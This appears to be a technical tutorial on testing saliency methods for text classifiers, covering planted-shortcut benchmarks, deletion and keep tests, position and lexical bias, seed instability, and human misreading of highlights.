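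Huang and Chan evaluated Grad-ELLM on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. For each method, they blanked out tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be blanked, and measured how much the output changed. They adjusted the chances so that every method blanked the same expected share of tokens. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets with both models, at 0.919 against 0.887 for the next best method with one model and 0.520 against 0.517 with the other. Most of the larger lead came from a dataset of yes-or-no questions. On SST2, a standard set of short film reviews, Grad-ELLM did barely better than random scores with one model (0.315 against 0.312) and worse with the other (0.431 against 0.466). When Huang and Chan reversed the test and kept the highest-scoring tokens, no method was clearly best.

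## Choosing a saliency method with planted shortcuts

Saliency formulas can give contradictory results for the same text and classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Bastings and colleagues, includes a review in which the gradient norm ranks the name "eastwood" highest and gradient times input ranks it lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates famous names with one label could find evidence for or against that suspicion in this review, depending on the formula.

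Comparing saliency formulas with the words that actually decided a prediction would show which formula is most accurate, but those words are normally unknown. Nobody can identify them by reading the roughly 109 million parameters of the standard version of BERT, for example. Researchers have therefore used stand-ins, such as the words that people would highlight, or the drop in the predicted probability when a word is removed. Bastings and colleagues note that different stand-ins have led to different recommendations.

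Human highlights are a poor substitute for an audit. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested three language models on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. They measured faithfulness by checking whether the top-ranked words alone preserve the prediction, and found no detectable correlation between faithfulness and how well the ranking matched the human marks (all coefficients were below 0.04 in absolute value).

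Bastings and colleagues test saliency methods on a classifier that is known to rely on particular tokens. They plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the classifier has learned it, and count how often each method ranks the planted tokens highest.

### Planting the shortcut

The planted tokens are nonsense words that occur nowhere in the original data, so no existing text contradicts the rule that links them to a label. Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule:

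- Single token: one nonsense word always means label 0, and another always means label 1.
- Token in context: the same words determine the label only if a further nonsense word also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: both words occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules exist because real shortcuts often span several tokens. In "3 out of 10", the "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review, and the four tokens must appear close together in that order. Filippova and Ebert, two members of the team, demonstrate the ordered pair with the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" contains only one of the words, so it keeps its original, positive label.

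To make an artificial example, Bastings and colleagues drew a text at random from the dataset, picked a label at random, inserted the tokens matching that label at random positions and replaced the old label with the new one. These examples made each training set 20% larger, so about one text in six contained the shortcut. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single nonsense words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. Otherwise, a single nonsense word would have been enough to identify an artificial example.

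They planted each rule in three datasets:

- SST2, whose film review excerpts average 20 tokens.
- IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long.
- A set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. One toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, whereas the label of a film review depends on its overall sentiment.

They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on each version. This gave 18 classifiers with a planted shortcut and six trained on the original data for comparison.

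### Checking that the classifier learned it

A planted shortcut can test a saliency method only if the classifier uses the shortcut. To check that it does, Bastings and colleagues built test sets in which every text contains the shortcut and has the label that the rule prescribes. A classifier that learned the rule should get close to 100% on them, while one trained without the nonsense words should get about 50%, because the labels are unrelated to the rest of the text.

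Both expectations held. Every shortcut classifier scored at least 99.7%, and every classifier without the shortcut scored 50%. The shortcut classifiers' accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so they had learned the real task as well as the shortcut.

In about half of the artificial texts, the review's own sentiment agrees with the planted label, so a classifier might use words like "charming" as well as the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with test texts in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, and got very similar results.

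### Scoring the methods

They used two measures. Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts, $\text{top}_k(x)$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring tokens of text $x$, and $G(x)$ contains its planted tokens. The mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to see all the planted tokens:

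$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \min\{\, r : G(x) \subseteq \text{top}_r(x) \,\}$$

Suppose a method ranks "onea" first, "fun" second and "zeroa" fifth. For this text, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 5. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 2 for token pairs and 1 for single tokens.

Besides the gradient methods, the comparison included LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME blanks out random subsets of the tokens, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens remain. Each token's weight in the linear model is its saliency score.

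The table gives each method's precision as a range over the three datasets. Integrated gradients uses the better baseline for each model, which is the mask token for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts per example.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
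| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Mean gradient | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

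For BERT, the gradient norm is the best choice. It scored below 0.96 only once, with the token-in-context rule on the long IMDB reviews. The mean gradient uses the same gradient vectors but scores less than half as high, so averaging their components lost information that the vectors contained.

For the LSTM, the gradient norm does badly on pairs of tokens. A method that always ranks one of the two tokens at the top and misses the other gets a precision of 0.5. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged.

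Testing a saliency method on single-token shortcuts can be misleading. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in all three datasets. But on IMDB with the token-in-context rule, its precision was 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, so an auditor would have had to read most of a typical review's ranking to see both tokens. The gradient norm had a mean rank of 22 on the same texts.

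The mean rank can also show that a method with low precision is still useful. In the toxicity data, the gradient norm ranked the LSTM's single planted token first in only 37% of comments, but the token's mean rank was 2, so anyone who looked at the top few tokens would usually have seen it.

### Settings that change the result

Integrated gradients on BERT is very sensitive to the baseline. On IMDB with a single-token shortcut, precision was 0.99 with the hidden-word token as the baseline and 0.28 with the padding token, which fills up short texts to a fixed length. The choice of scalar also matters, since switching from the logit to the probability lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.27 on the toxicity data with a single-token shortcut. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so extra computation won't make up for a bad baseline.

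With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients on BERT had the same precision as gradient times input, to two decimal places, in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. BERT's design may explain this, although Bastings and colleagues did not test the explanation. BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer, so doubling the vector's length should have almost no effect on the output. Gradient times input measures the effect of changing that length, so it would be close to zero for both decisive and irrelevant tokens. Integrated gradients would add nothing, because the path from zero to the text also changes only the lengths of the vectors.

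LIME's precision depends on how many altered texts it uses. On BERT, with single-token shortcuts in the toxicity data, precision rose from 0.67 with 100 altered texts to 0.98 with 1,000, and going to 3,000 helped little. Precision also depended on which token replaced the blanked ones. On SST2 with the token-in-context rule, it was 0.88 with BERT's unknown-word token and 0.62 with its mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word token appears during fine-tuning and the mask token does not. LIME is a reasonable second choice for BERT, but it runs the classifier a thousand times or more per text, while the gradient norm takes one forward and one backward pass.

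### A lower score in an earlier experiment

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried to find single-token shortcuts in SST2, but their saliency scores ranked the right token first only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the step that reduces each token's vector to one number. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the vector's components for both the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They considered the norm unsuitable because it has no sign.

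This is probably only part of the explanation. The mean gradient scored about three times as high (0.41) in the test by Bastings and colleagues, which used the same dataset and the same kind of shortcut, so something else about the two experiments must have differed too.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues got much better results on a shortcut that nobody had planted, though they used a more lenient criterion. They took 100 IMDB reviews that contained a numeric rating and checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This was true for 64% of reviews with gradients, 78% with integrated gradients and 1.7% with random scores.

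It's hard to say how good 78% is, because the rating may not have mattered much in some reviews. Setting it to the opposite extreme flipped only 38% of the predictions. Where the rating mattered little, a faithful method would be right to leave it out of the top five. A planted shortcut nearly removes this ambiguity, because the classifier follows the rule in almost every text.

### How far the results carry over

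Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier once and tested one saved version of it, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. A gap as large as 0.99 against 0.41 would very likely remain if the training were repeated, but a gap like 0.78 against 0.71 is too small to justify choosing one method over another. All the tasks involved sorting English texts into two classes. Filippova and Ebert recommend the gradient norm only for BERT classifiers that read a single text, and advise repeating the test if the shortcuts are based on syntax or on the overlap between two texts.

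The planted rules are also easier targets than most real shortcuts, because they always give the right label when they apply. A real shortcut, such as "Spielberg" in a film review, shifts the odds only a little, and the classifier weighs it against the rest of the review. A method that finds a decisive token may well miss one that has a small influence. Failure on a planted shortcut is therefore strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence for it.

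### Deleting or keeping the top tokens

Planting requires retraining, which an auditor can't always do. The common alternative is to alter the texts and leave the classifier as it is. Take the top-scoring tokens of a text, say the top 20%, and call this set $r$. If the classifier relied on them, its prediction should collapse without them and survive with nothing else. The standard measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

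$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text, $x \setminus r$ is the text without the top tokens, and $p(r)$ is the probability when only those tokens remain. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness. By this definition its sufficiency should be close to zero, although some papers rescale the measure so that higher is better.

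In an illustration from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being "positive". Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the probability to 0.72, and this drop of 0.06 is the sufficiency score. With no text, the probability is 0.50. The full text therefore raises it by 0.28, and the two words alone raise it by 0.22, which is 79% as much.

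Deleting words can leave a text like "gorgeous seductive", which is not a sentence and resembles few of the texts the model was trained on. When a probability falls after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of an important word or merely the damage to the text. If the model handles damaged input badly, any ranking, even a random one, can get a high comprehensiveness score.

Basu and Chakraborty address this by comparing each set of top tokens with 50 random sets of the same size from the same text. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve the prediction less well than the top tokens do. In the illustration, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. A useless ranking would get about 50%, and a win rate below that means the top tokens preserve the prediction less well than random ones do.

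The test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets, and two kinds of saliency score, one from gradients and one from the models' attention weights, for a total of 56 combinations. When only the top 20% of tokens were kept, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were for gradient scores. On the short reviews of SST2, gradient scores did worse than random for five of the seven models. In the review of the "gorgeous" film, "a" had the highest gradient score for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and none of the three adjectives were among the top-scoring tokens.

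These results don't contradict the gradient norm's near-perfect scores on BERT, because they come from different models and a different test. Basu and Chakraborty also don't state how they reduced the gradient to one number, and that choice alone can halve a score in tests with planted shortcuts. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a method that works on BERT will work on a generative model.

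### How the deletion test can go wrong

The result can depend on how the tester removes tokens. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test but filled each gap with a random token from another example, after excluding tokens that indicate a label. This keeps the text at its original length. In their illustration, "gorgeous" and "seductive" then preserve 39% of the prediction instead of 79%, and the two words' win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

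Switching from deletion to replacement changed the win rate most for the attention scores of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on e-SNLI, from 86.4% to 42.6%. The same scores therefore look very faithful with deletion but worse than random with replacement. The win rate of the gradient scores for that model and dataset hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). For attention scores on the long IMDB reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review damages it more than filling the gaps does. However, the tokens borrowed for replacement can carry some evidence about the label. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both versions and treating a difference between them as uncertainty about the scores.

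Which method does better can depend on how many tokens are kept. Basu and Chakraborty varied this number for GPT-2 on German texts. With the top 10% of tokens kept, gradient scores had a win rate of 54.5% and attention scores 47.2%. With the top 50% kept, gradient scores had 42.0% and attention scores 66.6%.

Even the wording of the prompt can change the win rate of gradient scores, which was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% for GPT-2 with three phrasings of the e-SNLI task. However, GPT-2 couldn't do the task with any of these phrasings. Its accuracy was between 31% and 34%, which is about chance for three classes.

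Basu and Chakraborty compared gradient scores, integrated gradients, LIME and attention on BERT by how much of the prediction the top tokens preserved. Gradient scores came last on SST2 (0.394, with LIME first at 0.617) and first on IMDB (0.519, with LIME at 0.182). In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, the gradient norm was the best method on both datasets. The results may differ partly because a planted token decides the label alone, while the sentiment of an ordinary review is spread over many words, and the top fifth of a 20-token excerpt is only four tokens.

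### Keeping the same amount of text

Other tests, such as the evaluation of Grad-ELLM, blank each token with a probability that depends on its score. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.8 stays with probability 0.8, and the tester measures how close the output remains to the original. This uses the whole ranking and avoids an arbitrary cut-off at 20%.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in the original form of this test. A method whose scores are high on average leaves more words in the text, which usually keeps the output closer to the original. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores left about 80 words on average, while the gradient methods left between 18 and 21. Random scores therefore beat the gradient methods on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.086 to 0.089 (higher is better).

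To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score in a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and each $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and keep 1.6. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan apply the same target to every method, repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, and take the area under the resulting curve.

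After the correction, random scores came last on the same reviews, at 0.551, and the gradient methods scored between 0.568 and 0.585. The correction reversed the order, but the differences were small. On SST2, the methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the wrong tokens highest.

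The corrected test can still give opposite results depending on whether it keeps or removes high-scoring tokens. On SST2, for both Llama and Mistral, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients all beat random scores when the test kept those tokens and did worse than random scores when it removed them. An auditor who ran only one version of the test might therefore be confident in a wrong conclusion.

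These tests all infer a token's importance from how a model behaves on altered texts, so the results depend on how the texts are altered. With a planted shortcut, the tester knows in advance which tokens should rank highest. Planting a shortcut is therefore the better way to choose a saliency method whenever the model can be retrained.

### A procedure for choosing a method

The following steps adapt the protocol of Bastings and colleagues to an auditor's own data and model.

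1. Decide what kind of shortcut to look for. If the worry is a single name, a one-token rule is enough. If it is a phrase such as "7 out of 10", plant a pair as well, because success on single tokens doesn't carry over.
2. Choose nonsense words and add them to the model's vocabulary. A real word can also serve, provided that no text in the data contradicts the rule.
3. Copy a random sample of training texts, about a fifth as many as the dataset contains. Insert the planted tokens and set the labels by the rule. For a pair, also insert single planted tokens into some ordinary texts and leave their labels alone.
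4. Train the same type of model twice with the same settings, once on the original data and once on the mixed data. The two should do about equally well on the ordinary test set.
5. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The model with the shortcut should be right almost every time and the other at chance. If the first model falls well short, it hasn't learned the rule properly, and the planted tokens can't serve as the truth.
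6. Score the test texts with every candidate method. Write down the full configuration, including the norm, the scalar, the baseline and the number of steps.
7. Compute precision at $k$ and the mean rank for each method, and for random scores as a control. Repeat the training a few times with different random seeds to see how stable the order is.
8. Use the winning configuration, unchanged, on the classifier under audit.

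For a BERT classifier, the gradient norm is the obvious method to test first. If it performs best, the auditor still needs another way to tell which class a word supports, because the norm has no sign.

A language model that classifies from a prompt alone has no task-specific training set for planting shortcuts. The auditor could try putting the nonsense words into the prompt's solved examples, then check in the same way that the model follows the rule. If it doesn't, only the removal tests are left. The auditor should run them with both deletion and replacement, keep several different fractions of the text, and compare every result with that for random tokens. If the ranking of the methods changes between versions of the tests, the tests have not identified a best method for that model.

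## Ways saliency scores mislead

A test with planted shortcuts shows whether a method finds a decisive token when one exists. Many texts in a real audit contain no such token, but every method still ranks some token first. That token may rank first because of its position in the text or random choices made in training. People can also misread correct scores.

### Top tokens in meaningless texts

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset used only "table", "the" and the full stop, another only full stops and commas, and a third used different punctuation marks. On each dataset, they trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger model, ten times each with different random seeds. The classifiers' F1 scores were between 0.33 and 0.55, or about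 chance.

They then recorded the highest-scoring token in each of 1,000 test texts. An unbiased method should pick each of the 20 positions about 5% of the time. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$\text{JS}(P, U) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i u_i \log_2 \frac{u_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + u_i}{2}$$

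Here $p_i$ is the share of texts in which position $i$ comes first, pooled over the ten seeds, and $u_i$ is 1/20. The distance would be 0.39 if one position came first in 42% of the texts and the other 19 shared the rest equally, and 0.53 if that position came first in 60%.

The comparison covered six methods, including SHAP, which estimates a token's average effect on the output when added to different subsets of the other tokens. The table gives each method's position bias.

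| Method | BERT, three words | BERT, stops and commas | BERT, punctuation | ModernBERT, three words | ModernBERT, stops and commas | ModernBERT, punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
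| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns. With BERT, the methods mostly favoured tokens near the end of the text. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token.

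Switching from BERT to ModernBERT reduced position bias in 13 of the 18 comparisons but increased lexical bias in 15. Lexical bias is computed with the same distance as position bias, but over kinds of token instead of positions. For the plain gradient on the punctuation data, it rose from 0.34 with BERT to 0.56 with ModernBERT.

Removal tests did not reveal the bias in the token rankings. On the punctuation data, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, and 0.00 for the plain gradient. Deleting tokens hardly changes the output of a classifier that has learned nothing, so a heavily biased ranking gets the same score as an unbiased one.

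These results seem to clash with the gradient norm's near-perfect scores on shortcuts planted in BERT, but the two experiments measure different errors. A planted token decides the label, so its gradient can easily exceed the background differences between positions. When no token matters, those background differences are all that is left, and a ranking turns even a tiny one into a first place. The gradient can therefore be very good at finding a strong cue and still report a cue where none exists. (Kamp and colleagues used a toolkit's default settings and do not state how they reduced the gradient to one number, so their plain gradient may not be exactly the gradient norm.)

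Most real shortcuts fall between these extremes, so they stand out only if their scores exceed the background. In an audit, position bias would raise the scores of words that tend to occur in a favoured place. Film reviews often open with "this" or "I", and a rating such as "9/10" often comes last, so any of these could rank high even if it had little influence on the label.

### Texts with a real cue, and texts without one

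Kamp and colleagues also tested the models on a task they could learn, telling whether a text describes causes. They built each text from three sentences that all stated a causal relation, or three that did not, and used all six orders of each set, so the order carried no information about the label. Both models reached F1 scores above 0.98.

This time the researchers recorded which of the three sentences contained the top token, so the results measure bias by sentence position rather than token position. The biases were smaller, and the plain gradient no longer stood out. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. On causal texts, the most biased method was integrated gradients for BERT and SHAP for ModernBERT. SHAP's bias on ModernBERT was 0.11, compared with 0.01 for LIME. An auditor therefore can't correct for bias by picking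 whichever method did best on random data.

The methods also gave top scores to more function words and punctuation marks in the non-causal texts. The classifier can recognise those texts by the absence of words like "because", but only tokens that are present can receive a saliency score. In an audit, the word list for such a class might be full of commas and articles, which an auditor could easily mistake for shortcuts.

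### A control with shuffled labels

Auditors could adapt the random-label experiments by Kamp and colleagues as a control in real audits. They would train a second classifier on shuffled labels, make a word list from it in the same way, and compare the two lists. Kamp and colleagues did not test the control in this form.

1. Shuffle the labels of the training texts at random. Each class keeps its size, but words now predict labels only by chance.
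2. Train the same type of model with the same settings, and check that it does no better than chance on new texts.
3. Score the audit texts with the same method and build the list in the same way.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and seeds. Kamp and colleagues found that the pattern of bias differed between seeds by more than random noise could explain, so one control isn't enough.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "this" has the top score in 12% of the reviews that contain it with the real classifier, and in 11% with the control classifiers. Its place on the real classifier's list of top words is then no evidence of a shortcut. If "Spielberg" has the top score in 30% of its reviews with the real classifier and in 4% with the controls, the real labels probably contribute to its high scores. An auditor could compute these percentages for every word that occurs often enough.

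If a word's score doesn't depend on the labels, its score with the real classifier is one more draw from the same distribution as its scores with the controls. With ten controls, the word has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest with the real classifier. Out of 1,000 such words, about 91 would do so by chance. The auditor therefore needs either many controls or a large margin before treating a word as suspect.

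Comparing ranks or shares is safer than comparing raw scores, because the overall size of the gradients may differ between the two classifiers. A large model trained for long enough can also memorise shuffled labels, and it may then respond strongly to rare names that identify single texts. High accuracy on the shuffled training texts would be a sign of this. A word such as "this" may still be a shortcut even if it ranks high on both lists, and the auditor has to find out by changing the word in actual texts.

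### Comparing two methods

Running a second saliency method takes less compute than retraining. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method's choices were from those of the other five. In all six combinations of model and random dataset, the method whose favoured positions differed most from the others' was also the most biased by position. In four of the six, the method whose favoured kinds of token differed most was also the most biased by kind of token.

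Disagreement between saliency methods is a useful warning, but the auditor should not settle it by majority vote. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, the gradient norm was often right when most other methods missed part of the shortcut. When two methods disagree about a word, the auditor should test that word directly.

Agreement between two saliency methods means more if the methods work differently. Gradient times input uses the same gradients as the gradient norm, so both may show the same background pattern, and LIME is a better second method for BERT. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a developer can alter a model's gradients while leaving its predictions almost unchanged, so an audit of another party's model also needs other kinds of evidence.

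### Same predictions, different words

Two classifiers can agree on nearly every label and still give their highest scores to different words. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on the same data, using four datasets and four models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Both classifiers in a pair started from the same pretrained language model, but their added classification layers had different random starting weights. The two gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts.

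When a pair of classifiers agreed on a text's label, Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of tokens for each classifier using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. In one example, both classifiers label as positive a review that calls a film a "deftly wrought suspense yarn". The top tokens are "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two pieces of "deftly" for the other. The sets share two of ten distinct tokens, so the similarity is 20%.

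They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one that had the same pretrained language model but random weights in the added layers. The table gives the average similarity over the 16 combinations of dataset and model. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the text.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
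| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 68% share about four fifths of their tokens. This overlap is well above chance, but the gradient norm's top tokens were just as similar when one of the classifiers had never learned the task. Much of a gradient ranking may therefore come from the pretrained language model. The shuffled-label control would help here too, because its classifiers start from the same pretrained model.

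Two classifiers with the same predictions need not have the same saliency scores, though Zafar and colleagues argue that they should. Plain gradients depend only on the function a network computes, a property called implementation invariance. If two networks have different gradients, they therefore compute different functions, even if they agree on most test labels. Zafar and colleagues themselves suggest that redundancy may be one cause. A favourable review usually contains several words of praise, and one classifier may rely on some of them while the other relies on others, so each ranking could be right for its own classifier.

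Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found more agreement. They trained BERT from two initialisations and correlated the tokens' gradient norms between the two models. The correlation was 0.91 on short film reviews and 0.81 on the longer IMDB reviews. The scores as a whole can correlate strongly even if many tokens move in or out of the top quarter, so these figures are consistent with the lower overlap.

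Some later methods produce more stable explanations. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) repeated the comparison on ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and its method, ALTI, gave more consistent rankings than gradient methods. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences with SHAP. For BERT on IMDB, the highest-scoring quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of reviews. Sentence scores were more stable than token scores in 8 of 12 dataset-model combinations, but they can't show which word in a sentence is the shortcut.

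In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers of French newspaper articles trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy, but their explanations varied. They recommend describing the whole distribution of explanations.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested when this variation is large. They fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models on ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other, and kept 100 with equal accuracy. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses special rules to pass the output score back through the layers. The scores were stable across models, as each model's scores for a text had a correlation close to 1 with the average scores of the other models.

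Then they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the label. The models could still classify every sentence correctly, but for the class without a marker word the correlation fell to about 0.7. In that class, words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word seemed to get the highest average scores. As in the experiments of Kamp and colleagues, the scores are least reliable when the sentence has no marker word.

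An auditor of one deployed classifier has to score that classifier, because a copy retrained with a different seed may use different words. To find out whether classifiers learn shortcuts from a dataset, an auditor should train several with different seeds and report how many of them rank each word highly. If the list of high-ranking words for one class changes from seed to seed while the list for the other stays the same, the unstable class may have no marker words of its own.

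### Confident predictions from leftover words

An older experiment shows that low scores can mislead too. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied models that predate BERT. They repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest gradient-times-input score, as long as the prediction stayed the same. A question about what the inventor Tesla had spent a sponsor's money on shrank to the single word "did", yet the model still answered correctly from the accompanying paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

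SNLI hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words. People got 76% of entailment examples right with the full hypothesis and 28% with the shortened one. Across the tasks, people had little or no preference for the remaining words over those left by random deletion.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident predictions on real texts, but nothing in it teaches the model to be unsure about fragments. They therefore trained the models further to maximise

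$$\sum_{(x,\, y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $x$ is an ordinary text with label $y$, $\tilde{x}$ is a shortened text and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The entropy $H$ is highest when the model considers all answers equally likely. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. The average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, but the hypotheses in SNLI grew only from 1.5 to 2.2, so the remedy was partial.

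In another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" had the lowest score, although nobody could answer the question without it. Feng and colleagues argue that the score was correct and that the model was wrong to ignore the name. An odd ranking can therefore accurately reflect how the model behaves.

Scores can also change sharply when the text changes. In one example, which scored words by deleting each in turn rather than by using gradients, the text was a question about a company that had won a free advertisement. "Advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. An auditor who deletes words to find the ones a model needs could therefore be left with "did" and report it as a shortcut. To guard against this, the auditor can recompute the scores after each deletion and check whether the same number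 of words chosen at random from the text preserves the prediction just as often.

### How people misread highlighted text

Auditors often view saliency scores as coloured highlights, with darker shades for higher scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the shades correctly. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short reviews each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. The shades were random, so the words gave no information about the right answer.

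The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell for longer words. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than neutral words with the same shade. One worker gave a full stop only a 3, despite its shade, because they couldn't see why it would matter.

Word length also affected the ratings in a study with German sentences and in one with real integrated-gradients scores. A word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German study.

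*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found the word-length effect again with Wikipedia sentences, but no significant effect of position when the shades were random. The shade of a neighbouring word also affected ratings. If "New" is darker than "York", readers tend to overrate "York", because the two words form a phrase. A darker neighbour that isn't part of the same phrase tends to have the opposite effect. With real SHAP scores, neighbours again influenced the ratings, but the pattern for left and right neighbours was different.

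These errors are a problem for audits because many shortcuts are short or look unimportant. An auditor can easily underrate a "7" from a film rating, a "no" in a hypothesis or a stray punctuation mark. The participants were laypeople, and specialists may do better. The simplest precaution is to show the scores as bar charts instead of colours. When Schuff and colleagues did this, the effect of word length disappeared, although most of the other effects remained. An auditor can also sort the tokens by score and decide how many to examine before looking at the words.

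## Combining scores into word lists and word clouds

A highlighted text shows which words mattered to one prediction, but readers easily take it for a general rule. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) tested two such rules. In a film review that a RoBERTa classifier had correctly labelled positive, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02, which suggests that strongly positive words get high scores and function words get scores near zero. Across the other reviews, only 3.1% of the words that are more positive than "memorable" scored at least 0.48. The minimum score has to be lowered to −0.01 for the first rule to hold 90% of the time, which makes the rule nearly useless. The second rule, that function words score between −0.05 and 0.05, held 64% of the time.

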